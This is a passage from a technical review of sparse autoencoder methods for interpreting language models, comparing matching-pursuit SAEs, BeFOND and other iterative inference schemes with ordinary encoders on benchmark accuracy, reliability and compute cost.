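| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| MP-SAE | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The MP-SAE has the least accurate atoms of the four in 768 dimensions and the most accurate in 256. This fits the theory that one-pass encoders perform worst when features overlap strongly. Under heavy superposition, an MP-SAE can learn better atoms than an ordinary SAE even if its later steps fit noise.

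### How reliable are the scores?

The language-model results depend on benchmarks, so benchmark noise could make an MP-SAE look worse than it is. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six SAEBench evaluations. In one check, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, then used the spread of the scores to calculate the smallest difference between two single evaluations that can be trusted at 95% confidence. This is about 3.9 times the standard deviation.

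For single-latent accuracy, this threshold is 0.035 in SAEBench's original probing test, which has five datasets, but 0.004 in a newer version with 113 datasets. The MP-SAE tests used the newer version, which Chanin's audit found to be the most reliable measure.

Another check tested whether SAEs with better probing scores have more accurate atoms, using 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, including matching pursuit SAEs. For single-latent probing, the rank correlation between probing score and MCC was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the kind of concept. It was generally higher when the classifier could use more latents. The MP-SAE's low probing scores on Gemma are therefore evidence, though imperfect, that its latents are worse.

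The absorption result has no such support. Chanin left absorption out of the audit because that test is meant to diagnose one defect, not to measure overall quality.

Two other tests failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) scores how selectively removing a concept's latents damages that concept's classifier. When many latents were removed, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) uses latents to remove a bias from a classifier. On this test, a perfect SAE, with the true atoms and codes, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. Neither had been practical to run on the MP-SAEs because of their slow encoder, so leaving them out takes little away from that comparison. The failures matter more for Sun and colleagues' work on refining codes with ISTA, because part of their favourable evidence on Pythia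 came from a targeted-probe test.

The thresholds account only for randomness in the evaluation, but retraining the same design also changes the score. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs three times each, only seven of 34 scores could be used to tell the designs apart with confidence. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The other three were the probing scores on the larger collection with one latent and with five, and the overall score on RAVEL, the test of selective interventions.

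### An earlier comparison on GPT-2

In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues compared iterative and one-pass inference on GPT-2 Small and found them equally interpretable. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on 406 million tokens, one with an ordinary ReLU encoder, one with an encoder that had a hidden layer, and one with the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), an iterative solver for the L1 problem. Each latent in the LCA has an internal state that rises with the match between its atom and the activation. Active latents lower the states of latents whose atoms overlap with theirs, which is a form of explaining away.

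GPT-4o described 500 random latents from each method, based on the ten tokens that activated each latent most strongly. A second copy of GPT-4o then used each description to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The median F1 of these predictions was about 0.6 for both the SAE and the LCA, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer.

This is weak evidence about how good iterative inference can be. The LCA had a higher reconstruction error than the SAE (0.070 against 0.061) but used about half as many latents, so it isn't clear which method was better at inference. O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimized the LCA for an experiment of this size, and think this is probably why it scored lower than the hidden-layer encoder.

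The encoder with a hidden layer is more powerful than an ordinary one and reconstructed better with fewer latents, yet its latents were easier to describe. So a more powerful encoder doesn't always lead to worse latents, and the MP-SAE's problems need a more specific explanation.

### One correction instead of many

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran a series of experiments on SynthSAEBench to improve SAEs, mostly without human help. It found a 2010 paper on LISTA, which turns a few ISTA iterations into network layers, and adapted the method into an encoder. This encoder first computes an ordinary code and its residual. It then applies the same weights to the residual, adds 0.3 times the result to its first estimate, and selects the latents again with BatchTopK.

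Even one such correction can separate the activations $d_3$ and $0.8\,d_1$ in the three-atom example. Both give latent 1 a pre-activation of 0.8, but only the second contains feature 1. With a tied encoder that keeps two latents, the first code for $d_3$ is $0.8\,d_1 + d_3$, the residual is $(-0.8, 0)$, and the correction lowers latent 1 to $0.8 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. For $0.8\,d_1$, the first code is $0.8\,d_1 + 0.64\,d_3$, the residual is $(-0.512, -0.384)$, and the correction lowers latent 1 only to about 0.65. A threshold of 0.6 now correctly detects feature 1 only in $0.8\,d_1$.

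This search raised the best F1 to 0.97, and the new encoder contributed a few percentage points of the gain. Another change was to start training at a high L0 and gradually lower it. A single correction worked best. With more than three corrections, or with separately learned weights for each one, the variance explained went up but the latents followed the true features less closely. The MP-SAE has the same problem.

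Early results on language models were unclear. A correction of 0.3 seemed to break the SAEs, and the effect of smaller corrections was hard to tell from noise. Results also differed between tests, with TPP sometimes rising while SCR fell, but the audit later advised against using either test. Part of the improvement may be specific to SynthSAEBench, as with the leave-one-out rule.

### How BeFOND computes a code

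BeFOND runs many inference steps, both in training and in use, and has no encoder. It is named after a more general framework, Free-energy Online Natural-gradient Dynamics (FOND), with "Be" for Bernoulli, because each latent is a Bernoulli variable, either 1 (on) or 0 (off). BeFOND models an activation as the sum of the atoms that are on, plus Gaussian noise. The atoms don't have length one, because an atom's length has to represent how strong its feature usually is.

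Each latent also has a prior probability of being on, which is low for most latents. Ideally, inference would give the probability of every combination of latents for a given activation, but $m$ latents have $2^m$ combinations. BeFOND instead keeps one probability $r_i$ for each latent and adjusts these probabilities to minimize the free energy, which is the expected reconstruction error plus a penalty for departing from the prior. This is mean-field variational inference.

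The updates are easiest to write with the log-odds $u_i = \log\big(r_i/(1-r_i)\big)$. If the noise has variance 1, they change at the rate

$$\dot u_i = d_i^\top x \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i^\top d_j)\, r_j \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 \;-\; \beta\,(u_i - u_{0,i}).$$

The term $d_i^\top x$ is the projection that a simple one-pass encoder would use. The sum subtracts the interference caused by other latents, in proportion to how likely each is to be on. The next term penalizes turning on a long atom, and the last pulls the latent towards its prior log-odds $u_{0,i}$, with a strength $\beta$ that the user sets.

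Vafaii and colleagues work through the wet-lawn example. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 0.1. Each adds 2 to the wetness of the lawn, and rain also adds 3 to the wetness of the roof. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. When the measured wetness is 2 for the lawn and 3 for the roof, BeFOND gives rain a probability of 0.974. This lowers the log-odds of the sprinkler by about 3.5, which leaves it with a probability of 0.020, compared with the exact value of 0.033. Without this suppression, BeFOND would give the sprinkler a probability of 0.41.

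The best encoder with a single projection per latent gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.064. Averaged over all observations, its divergence from the exact probabilities is about 2.5 times BeFOND's. Vafaii and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, enough BeFOND updates beat every such encoder on average. One condition is that the atoms are not too long. If they all have the same length, a length below two standard deviations of the noise is short enough. With longer atoms, the updates can settle on any of several competing explanations. The proof also assumes a fixed prior, but the implementation replaces $u_{0,i}$ with more recent estimates during inference.

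### Learning rare features

BeFOND also changes how the atoms are learned. Ordinary gradient descent learns atoms for rare features more slowly because their latents are seldom active. If a feature occurs in isolation with probability $\rho$, the error in its atom shrinks like $e^{-\eta\rho t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the training time.

On SynthSAEBench, the most common features occur on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, a ratio of 800. With plain gradient descent, the slowest errors to correct therefore take at least 800 times as long as the fastest. Adam, the optimizer that most SAEs use, reduces this gap by rescaling the update for each parameter. In a simplified analysis by Vafaii and colleagues, the minimum gap with Adam is the square root of the ratio, or about 28 times.

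BeFOND divides each update by a matrix of how often latents, and pairs of latents, should be on according to the prior. This cancels $\rho$, so the error shrinks like $e^{-\eta t}$ for both rare and common features. The cancellation is exact only if the codes stay fixed during the update and the prior matches how often latents actually turn on.

The learning rule also treats the inferred probabilities as fixed and, unlike MP-SAE training, does not pass gradients back through the inference steps.

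### BeFOND on known features

Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. They compared it with ordinary SAEs, an MP-SAE and a mean-field baseline, which also infers its codes iteratively but learns its atoms with Adam. The rows marked "improved" are single runs in which they revived or protected inactive latents, lowered the learning rate towards the end and chose a new L0. The other rows are averages of three runs. Rare features are the least frequent quarter of the true features.

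| Method | MCC of atoms | F1 | F1, rare features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| MP-SAE | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| BatchTopK, improved | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.585 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, improved | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 | 367 |
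| Matryoshka, improved | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.846 | 495 |
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.3 |

BeFOND scores best on every measure, and by a wide margin on rare features. The MP-SAE also does far better here than with 4,096 latents. One likely reason is that every feature can now have its own latent, which leaves less of each activation for the MP-SAE to fit with unrelated atoms.

However, much of the gap to the ordinary SAEs comes from dead latents. Almost half of the JumpReLU SAE's latents never fired. The BatchTopK SAE still encodes in one pass, but the improved training raised its MCC from 0.536 to 0.812, about the same as the MP-SAE's. The comparison with the original recipes therefore greatly overstates how much iterative inference contributes.

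BeFOND also leads when there are fewer latents than features, a setting closer to real SAEs. With 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions, its MCC was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the Matryoshka SAE. In 384 dimensions, BeFOND was still at 0.80, while JumpReLU, the best one-pass SAE, had dropped to 0.71.

The benchmark suits latents that are either on or off. Each feature's strength averages between 4 and 5 when it is active, and typically varies by only about half a unit. Vafaii and colleagues also turned off the setting that makes a child feature stronger when its parent is strong. Features in a language model may vary much more in strength, and BeFOND has no simple way to represent that variation.

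#### Removing one part at a time

To test whether explaining away matters, Vafaii and colleagues trained a version without the interaction between latents. In 256 dimensions, where features overlap most, this version had an MCC of 0.28. Restoring only the suppressive interactions raised the MCC to 0.69. Because MCC here measures the atoms, not the codes, this is strong evidence that better inference during training can produce better atoms.

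The learning rule was just as important. With 16,384 latents, BeFOND reached an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. When Vafaii and colleagues kept its style of inference but replaced its learning rule with plain gradient descent, MCC stayed below 0.50 even after 100,000 updates. Despite its iterative inference, this version did worse than an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The team tuned each version separately, so other settings also differ, but those alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

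### BeFOND on Gemma 2 2B

For the language-model tests, Vafaii and colleagues used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, as Chanin had done. They trained each method on 50 million tokens, with between 16,384 and 524,288 latents. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, they tried different L0 values and kept the ones that scored best, so they compared each method's best results rather than codes with the same L0.

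The table shows the scores at the largest width. The probing columns give average accuracy on 113 tasks, and the RAVEL column gives the overall score. The last row is the best of Google DeepMind's published Gemma Scope SAEs at this width, which were trained on 8 billion tokens.

| Method | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.743 |
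| Mean-field with Adam | 0.751 | 0.786 | 0.685 |
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 0.774 | 0.811 | 0.756 |

BeFOND leads by 1.5 percentage points in single-latent probing, which means about 7% fewer errors. When the classifier can use five latents, the lead almost disappears and is below the audit's 0.008 threshold for a reliable difference. So BeFOND's better latents help most when a user wants a single latent for a concept.

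The gain on RAVEL is much bigger, at 7.9 points over BatchTopK. BeFOND was better both at changing the intended property and at leaving the others unchanged. Its leads on RAVEL and single-latent probing are well above both the audit's threshold of 0.004 and the variation between training runs, so neither is plausibly due to chance.

BeFOND also improved more than the BatchTopK SAE as the dictionary grew. From 16,384 to 524,288 latents, BeFOND's single-latent accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789 and its RAVEL score from 0.786 to 0.827, while the BatchTopK SAE's scores rose by only 0.006 and 0.019, respectively. A learning rule that helps rare features should have this effect, since the extra latents in a larger dictionary mostly have to represent rare features.

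#### How much data did it save?

Vafaii and colleagues emphasize that BeFOND needed much less data than Gemma Scope. At the largest width, it matched Gemma Scope's single-latent accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of Gemma Scope's 8 billion. But after 50 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAE also came within 0.001 of Gemma Scope's accuracy and within 0.01 of its RAVEL score. Most of the reduction in data therefore doesn't depend on iterative inference.

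Preprocessing may be part of the reason. Vafaii and colleagues whitened the activations for all the methods they trained, removing correlations between dimensions and giving every direction the same variance. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on unwhitened activations. The whitening statistics came from 500 million tokens, ten times as many as the training used.

Gemma Scope's SAEs at this width also have a lower L0 than the best BatchTopK SAE, at most 227 compared with a target of 800. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, single-latent accuracy rises steadily with L0, from 0.713 at 22 to 0.774 at 227, so a denser one might have scored higher.

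At smaller widths, the best Gemma Scope SAEs scored slightly higher than BeFOND on this measure, with 0.773 against 0.771 at about 16,000 latents and 0.779 against 0.776 at about 65,000. BeFOND therefore beat Gemma Scope in probing only with wide dictionaries, though it led on RAVEL at every width.

The comparison with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs is fairer because they had the same whitened data and the same number of tokens. But 50 million tokens is a very small budget, which favours a method that learns quickly. With billions of tokens, the ordinary SAEs might catch up. They also trained at a constant learning rate, while BeFOND's fell towards zero. On SynthSAEBench, a falling learning rate was one of the changes that together improved the ordinary SAEs so much.

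#### More steps for some uses than for others

Vafaii and colleagues also varied the number of inference steps after training. This is the closest they come to testing ITO, because the atoms stay the same. Probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, but RAVEL scores generally kept improving with more steps, up to a point that depended on the dictionary.

This may be because a probe can detect a concept as long as a latent is more active when the concept is present, and a few inference steps may be enough for that. More accurate inference may matter more for changing a property of an activation, because the code must contain the right latents with the right strengths for their removal to take away that property and little else.

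### Why did one method gain and the other lose?

Iterative inference is not enough by itself to beat ordinary SAEs on a language model. The mean-field baseline, like BeFOND, uses repeated updates and latents that are on or off, but it did worse than both ordinary SAEs on Gemma at every width. Its single-latent accuracy fell from 0.761 to 0.751 as the dictionary grew. But it had easily beaten the ordinary SAEs with their original recipes on SynthSAEBench, so doing well on synthetic data does not guarantee doing well on a language model.

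One reason for the baseline's poor probing scores may be the way it outputs its codes. AUC, another probing measure, is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. With one latent, the baseline's AUC equaled its accuracy to three decimal places at every width, as happens when a latent takes only two values and the classes are balanced. An ordinary latent's strength also carries information that a classifier can use. BeFOND's AUC was higher than its accuracy, so its latents had kept some of this information.

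The baseline and the MP-SAE both learn their atoms with a standard optimizer, and both performed worse than ordinary SAEs on Gemma. BeFOND, which has its own learning rule, performed better. This result and the synthetic experiment on the learning rule suggest that much of BeFOND's advantage comes from how it learns. But the baseline was also hard to train, and Vafaii and colleagues had to limit its gradients and skip some batches of data. It would be more informative to test BeFOND's inference with Adam on Gemma, and BatchTopK's encoder with a correction for rare features. The second test should be feasible, since Vafaii and colleagues cite recent work that applies a related correction to TopK SAEs.

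The inference steps differ in a way that could matter as well. Matching pursuit can give an atom any coefficient, so even a slight overlap with the residual is enough to bring in an unrelated atom. A BeFOND latent has to add roughly its whole atom or nothing. With $\beta = 1$ and a fixed prior, its probability settles above one half only if

$$d_i^\top \Big(x - \sum_{j \neq i} r_j d_j\Big) > \tfrac{1}{2}\|d_i\|^2 - u_{0,i}.$$

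The part of the activation that the other latents don't explain must therefore contain more than half of the atom, and even more if the latent is rarely on (which gives it a negative $u_{0,i}$). Accidental overlaps are seldom that large. Unlike matching pursuit, BeFOND can also turn a latent off again when a better explanation emerges.

Gradient flow may be another difference. Training can shape an MP-SAE's atoms to suit the algorithm's later steps, even if they then match the features less well. The LISTA-style encoder also passes gradients through its steps, and with too many steps it also fitted the activations better but the features worse. BeFOND avoids this pressure, but none of the experiments separates the effect of gradient flow from the effects of on-off latents and the learning rule.

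MP-SAE and BeFOND have not been compared under the same conditions on a language model. The MP-SAEs were trained on six times as many tokens as BeFOND, with a narrower dictionary and without whitening, and Vafaii and colleagues did not include an MP-SAE in their Gemma experiments. They tested BeFOND only on probing and RAVEL, so it is unknown whether it reduces absorption, where the MP-SAE did worst.

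Even if BeFOND's advantage holds up, users may not need its iterative inference after training. To check, one could freeze its atoms, train an ordinary one-pass encoder for them, and rerun the same tests. The scores would stay high if the benefit came from the atoms, and fall if it came at least partly from solving for each code.

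## What does iterative inference cost?

An encoder multiplies the activation by one large matrix. Most iterative methods repeat a multiplication of that size at every step, so on Gemma 2 2B, computing one code can take more arithmetic than running the language model. Using a table of the overlaps between atoms removes most of this arithmetic, but not necessarily most of the running time.

### Counting operations

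An ordinary encoder computes one dot product per latent. With $n$ entries in the activation and $m$ latents, that takes about $nm$ multiplications and as many additions, or $2nm$ operations. For Gemma 2 2B, $n$ is 2,304, so a pass over 32,768 latents takes about 0.15 billion operations. The language model has 2.6 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 5 billion. The encoder therefore adds about 3% to the computation needed to run the model.

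Matching pursuit recomputes all $m$ inner products at every step. With 85 steps, which is about the L0 of Chanin's sparser MP-SAEs, it takes 12.8 billion operations per token, roughly two and a half times as many as the language model uses.

Gradient pursuit takes more computation in the dense form that Google DeepMind uses. Each step multiplies by the whole dictionary three times to find the residual, the inner products, and how far to move, so 85 steps take 38.5 billion operations. Two of the three products involve a vector that is almost entirely zeros. Skipping the zeros would save nearly all the arithmetic in those two products, but usually no time on a GPU. ISTA needs two products per iteration, so 100 iterations take about 30 billion operations.

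OMP's refits add little arithmetic. Even solving the least-squares problem from scratch at each of the 85 steps would take fewer than a billion operations in total.

A pursuit algorithm needs more compute as L0 grows. Costa and colleagues' experiments on vision-language models used five steps, which take only five encoder passes. Sparse probing worked best on Gemma at an L0 of around 200, where matching pursuit would take 30 billion operations per token.

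The relative overhead can be lower for larger models. Llama 3.1 405B has activations with 16,384 entries and needs about 810 billion operations per token. Running 85 steps of matching pursuit with 131,072 latents would add about 45% to that count.

### Storing the overlaps in advance

The classical remedy is to compute the overlap between every pair of atoms once and store the results in an $m \times m$ table, the Gram matrix $G = D^\top D$. Matching pursuit then never has to recompute an inner product from the residual. If it has just given atom $i$ the coefficient $g_i$, it updates the whole list of inner products $p$ by subtracting a multiple of one column:

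$$p \leftarrow p - g_i\, G_{:,i}.$$

For $x = d_1 + d_2$ in the three-atom example, the first inner products are $(1, 1, 1.4)$, so matching pursuit picks $d_3$, whose column in the table is $(0.8, 0.6, 1)$. Subtracting 1.4 times this column gives the new inner products, $(-0.12, 0.16, 0)$, without using the residual. These are the same values as before.

Each step now changes $m$ numbers instead of computing $m$ dot products of length $n$. The first set of inner products still takes as much compute as one encoder pass, but the next 85 steps together add only about 4% to that. Gradient pursuit changes every coefficient in use at each step, so it must subtract several columns, but it still saves a lot of compute.

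| Method, for 32,768 latents | Billion operations per token | Encoder passes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.15 | 1 |
| Matching pursuit, 85 steps | 12.8 | 85 |
| Gradient pursuit, 85 steps, dense | 38.5 | 255 |
| ISTA, 100 iterations | 30 | 200 |
| Matching pursuit with stored overlaps | 0.16 | 1.04 |
| Gradient pursuit with stored overlaps | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B itself | about 5 | about 34 |

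The drawback is memory. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the table takes 4.3 GB for 32,768 latents, compared with 0.3 GB for the dictionary. Its size quadruples when the number of latents doubles, so at 131,072 latents it takes 69 GB and barely fits on an 80 GB GPU. At 524,288 latents, BeFOND's largest width, it would take 1.1 TB.

Building the table takes as much compute as $m$ encoder passes. For a fixed dictionary of 32,768 atoms, the table saves that much compute after about 400 tokens of matching pursuit, so it suits ITO well. During training, however, the atoms change at every update, and the program would have to rebuild the table for each batch. With 4,096 activations per batch, rebuilding takes 8 encoder passes per activation, still far less than 85. With 524,288 latents, it would take 128, more than the table saves.

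The table doesn't help methods whose codes have many nonzero entries. At this width, multiplying a full code by $G$ takes $2m^2$ operations, about seven times as many as multiplying it by $D$ and then by $D^\top$. Vafaii and colleagues therefore use the two smaller products in BeFOND and never build the table.

### Why sequential steps suit GPUs poorly

A GPU is fast because it can do thousands of calculations at once. An encoder uses one large matrix multiplication, which suits a GPU well, but a pursuit algorithm must run its steps in order because each choice depends on the residual from the previous step. If the steps are short, the GPU spends much of its time starting them and waiting for them to finish. Activations are independent of each other, so processing many together helps until memory runs out.

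Stored overlaps reduce arithmetic but increase the data the GPU must move for each activation. In a large batch, a direct matching pursuit step reads the dictionary once for all the activations. With stored overlaps, each activation needs a different column of the overlap table. Reading that column, then reading and rewriting the list of inner products, moves about 0.4 MB per activation at every step. An NVIDIA H100 GPU can do roughly 300 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte. Moving 0.4 MB therefore takes about as long as 120 million operations, not much less than the 151 million in a direct step.

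By this estimate, an 82-fold saving in arithmetic could save almost no time on large batches. Keeping the inner products in the GPU's small on-chip memory would avoid about two thirds of the memory traffic. The table should help much more when a model generates text one token at a time, because the direct method must then read the whole dictionary at every step for a single activation.

### Training an MP-SAE

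In Chanin's runs on Gemma 2 2B, training time depended heavily on the stopping rule. On one H100, an ordinary SAE took about 2 hours to train on 300 million tokens. An MP-SAE with no residual threshold and no step limit could take more than 100 hours. Adding a threshold and a limit of 300 or 400 steps cut this to about 24 hours. A version that always took 85 steps was more than three times faster than that, which suggests 8 hours or less.

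This last speedup makes sense even though the fixed and variable versions used about the same number of latents on average, because a batch finishes only when the activation that needs the most steps does. A few activations that need 300 steps can therefore delay all the others. The ratio of 300 to 85 is about 3.5, close to the measured speedup. Since the fixed version also reconstructed slightly better, Chanin recommends it.

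The 85 encoder passes made training only about four times slower, which is plausible if the measured times include running Gemma to produce the activations, as they usually do. Running Gemma up to layer 12 takes about 2 billion operations per token, and training an ordinary SAE of this width takes about 0.75 billion. Adding 12.8 billion for matching pursuit would make the total about five times larger, roughly in line with the measured times.

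Even so, a researcher could train many ordinary SAEs in these hours. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 of them for Gemma 2 2B in about 17 hours on two A800 GPUs, with about 500 million tokens per run. A researcher could also use the 24 hours needed for one MP-SAE to train an ordinary SAE on far more data, which would be a tougher comparison than training both on the same number of tokens.

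Matching pursuit also needs more memory during training, because passing gradients back through all the steps requires keeping every intermediate residual. For 85 steps and a batch of 4,096 activations, the residuals take about 3.2 GB stored as 32-bit numbers.

### Training BeFOND

BeFOND avoids this storage because it doesn't pass gradients through its inference steps, but it is still slow to train. Vafaii and colleagues timed the first million training tokens on eight H200 GPUs, with the activations already in GPU memory. The table gives the times in seconds.

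| Latents | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 33.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 65,536 | 119.0 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| 131,072 | 234.7 | 17.9 | 20.1 | 19.9 |
| 524,288 | 989.3 | 70.1 | 77.4 | 78.3 |

BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. Inference probably accounts for only about half of that time. BeFOND averages 16 inference steps during training, each with two products, so its inference takes about six times as much arithmetic as a complete BatchTopK training step. The rest of the time presumably goes to its learning rule, which solves a system of equations at every update, and to fitting the prior.

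The mean-field baseline took hardly any longer than BatchTopK, even though its 20 inference steps require about eight times the arithmetic of a BatchTopK training step. It ran in JAX, while the other methods ran in PyTorch, and it used smaller batches. Software differences may therefore matter as much as the number of steps, and a better implementation could make BeFOND considerably faster.

BeFOND needed about an eighth as much data as BatchTopK to reach similar accuracy in single-latent probing, but more time. At the largest width and the measured speed, the 6 million tokens that BeFOND needed to match Gemma Scope take about 1 hour and 40 minutes, while the 50 million that brought BatchTopK to almost the same accuracy would take just under an hour. The saving in data would matter more for a much larger language model, where producing the activations takes most of the compute.

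BeFOND's full run of 50 million tokens would take nearly 14 hours on the eight GPUs. Its advantage on RAVEL may justify the time, but nobody has shown how well BatchTopK would do if it were also given 14 hours.

### Making OMP faster

Mendoza-Smith made the most detailed measurements of inference alone, running OMP with 64 atoms on SAEs for Pythia-70M. A simple version on one CPU thread encoded about three tokens per second, compared with 67,000 for an ordinary SAE's encoder. OMP was therefore more than 21,000 times slower, whereas counting operations would predict a slowdown of about 64 times, or one encoder pass per atom.

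Mendoza-Smith then sped up the program for expander SAEs, whose atoms have only a few nonzero entries. For the dictionary with seven entries per atom, using only those entries made OMP 11 times faster. Updating the previous least-squares solution instead of solving from scratch brought the total speedup to 70 times, or 224 tokens per second. Running it on an A10G, a mid-range data-centre GPU, and encoding 1,024 activations at once raised the speed to about 11,600 tokens per second.

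Ordinary SAEs benefited much less. With an ordinary dictionary, OMP encoded 207 tokens per second, compared with 2.25 million for the encoder on the same GPU. However, the program was designed for atoms with few entries. With ordinary atoms, it ran out of memory at 1,024 activations and had to use 256. The slowdown of almost 11,000 times is therefore a poor estimate of the slowdown with a program written for ordinary dictionaries.

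Selecting several atoms per round gives a better trade-off between speed and error. The table shows each version's speed and the share of OMP's full error reduction that it achieves. The speeds are for the dictionary with seven entries per atom, using a further improved program.

| Rounds × atoms per round | Tokens per second | Slowdown against the encoder | Share of OMP's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
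| 64 × 1 | 13,305 | 135× | 100% |
| 32 × 2 | 26,605 | 68× | 97% |
| 16 × 4 | 53,924 | 33× | 94% |
| 8 × 8 | 107,529 | 17× | 87% |
| 4 × 16 | 214,774 | 8.4× | 72% |
| 2 × 32 | 410,614 | 4.4× | 51% |
| 1 × 64 | 689,364 | 2.6× | 21% |

For blocks of up to 32 atoms, halving the number of rounds almost doubles the speed, so the running time depends mostly on the number of rounds. Cutting the rounds from 64 to 16 makes the program four times faster and loses only 6% of the improvement. Selecting atoms in blocks could work less well for ordinary dictionaries, where one block may contain several near-duplicates.

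### Accuracy per operation

Adding a hidden layer to the encoder is another way to use more computation. In their synthetic experiments, O'Neill and colleagues plotted accuracy against total operations, including training. When they trained encoders on the true codes, those with a hidden layer all overtook the ordinary encoder at about the same total, regardless of width. Wider ones needed fewer training steps, but each step took more operations. The ordinary encoder had stopped improving by the time the others overtook it, so training it for longer would not have closed the gap.

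When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding reached its higher accuracy with about as many operations as an encoder with 256 hidden units. That is a lot of computation for a problem with only 16 features in eight dimensions, where a pass through 256 hidden units takes 48 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary encoder pass.

GPT-2 Small itself needs about 0.25 billion operations per token. By comparison, the ordinary encoder takes 0.026 billion, the hidden-layer encoder 0.3 billion, and the LCA's 100 steps about 5 billion if each step uses two dense products. The hidden-layer encoder therefore used about a seventeenth as many operations as the LCA, and its latents were also easier to describe. The LCA was not well tuned, but its results would have to improve a lot to justify the extra computation.

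### Cheaper compromises

Starting from the encoder's code can save iterations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, this helped FISTA only when it ran for ten iterations or fewer, but only such short runs need little enough compute to be practical. Ten iterations on the Gemma dictionary would take 3 billion operations per token, and 100 would take 30 billion.

Extra iterations may not improve the property a user cares about. They didn't reduce absorption in Sun and colleagues' tests, and BeFOND's probing accuracy peaked within a few steps. A user who only wants to detect concepts could therefore stop early. Doing so saves the most computation with wide dictionaries. At 524,288 latents, the ten steps used for BeFOND's reported results take about 48 billion operations, nine times as many as Gemma uses.

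The least compute-intensive option keeps the encoder's choice of latents and re-solves for their coefficients. For 85 latents on Gemma, this adds about a tenth of the arithmetic of an encoder pass. Mendoza-Smith's similar single-round version was still 2.6 times slower than the encoder and achieved only a fifth of OMP's gain. One LISTA-style correction adds about as much compute as another encoder pass, but its value on language models is unproven.

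### Which uses can afford it

Comparing dictionaries requires few tokens. Mendoza-Smith measured reconstruction on 5,000 held-out tokens, which take about 24 seconds to process even at 207 tokens per second. Decomposing a steering vector requires solving for only one code, so speed hardly matters.

For larger offline analyses, encoding time depends heavily on the implementation. O'Neill and colleagues searched 13.1 million tokens to find the text that activates each latent most strongly. Encoding that many would take almost 18 hours at 207 tokens per second, or about 16 minutes at 13,305. Researchers can also compute the codes once and store them. A code with 85 active latents takes up about 680 bytes, so the codes for all 13.1 million tokens would fit in 9 GB.

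Stored codes don't help when an experiment changes the activations and has to encode them again, or when a benchmark calls the encoder repeatedly rather than reusing codes. Chanin reports that sparse probing, RAVEL, TPP and SCR each take 20 to 40 minutes on an H100 for ordinary SAEs. If encoding took up only a tenth of a 30-minute test, an encoder 85 times slower would stretch the test to almost five hours. Chanin had to skip TPP and SCR for the MP-SAEs because encoding was too slow, although storing and reusing codes might make such tests practical.

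Iterative inference is hardest to justify for monitoring every token a model processes. An ordinary encoder at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers would add about 75% to the model's arithmetic, while direct matching pursuit at every layer would multiply it by more than 60. Storing overlaps would reduce the arithmetic, but the tables would need 112 GB of memory, and the steps would still have to run one after another. Mendoza-Smith recommends the trained encoder for online use and OMP for offline analysis.
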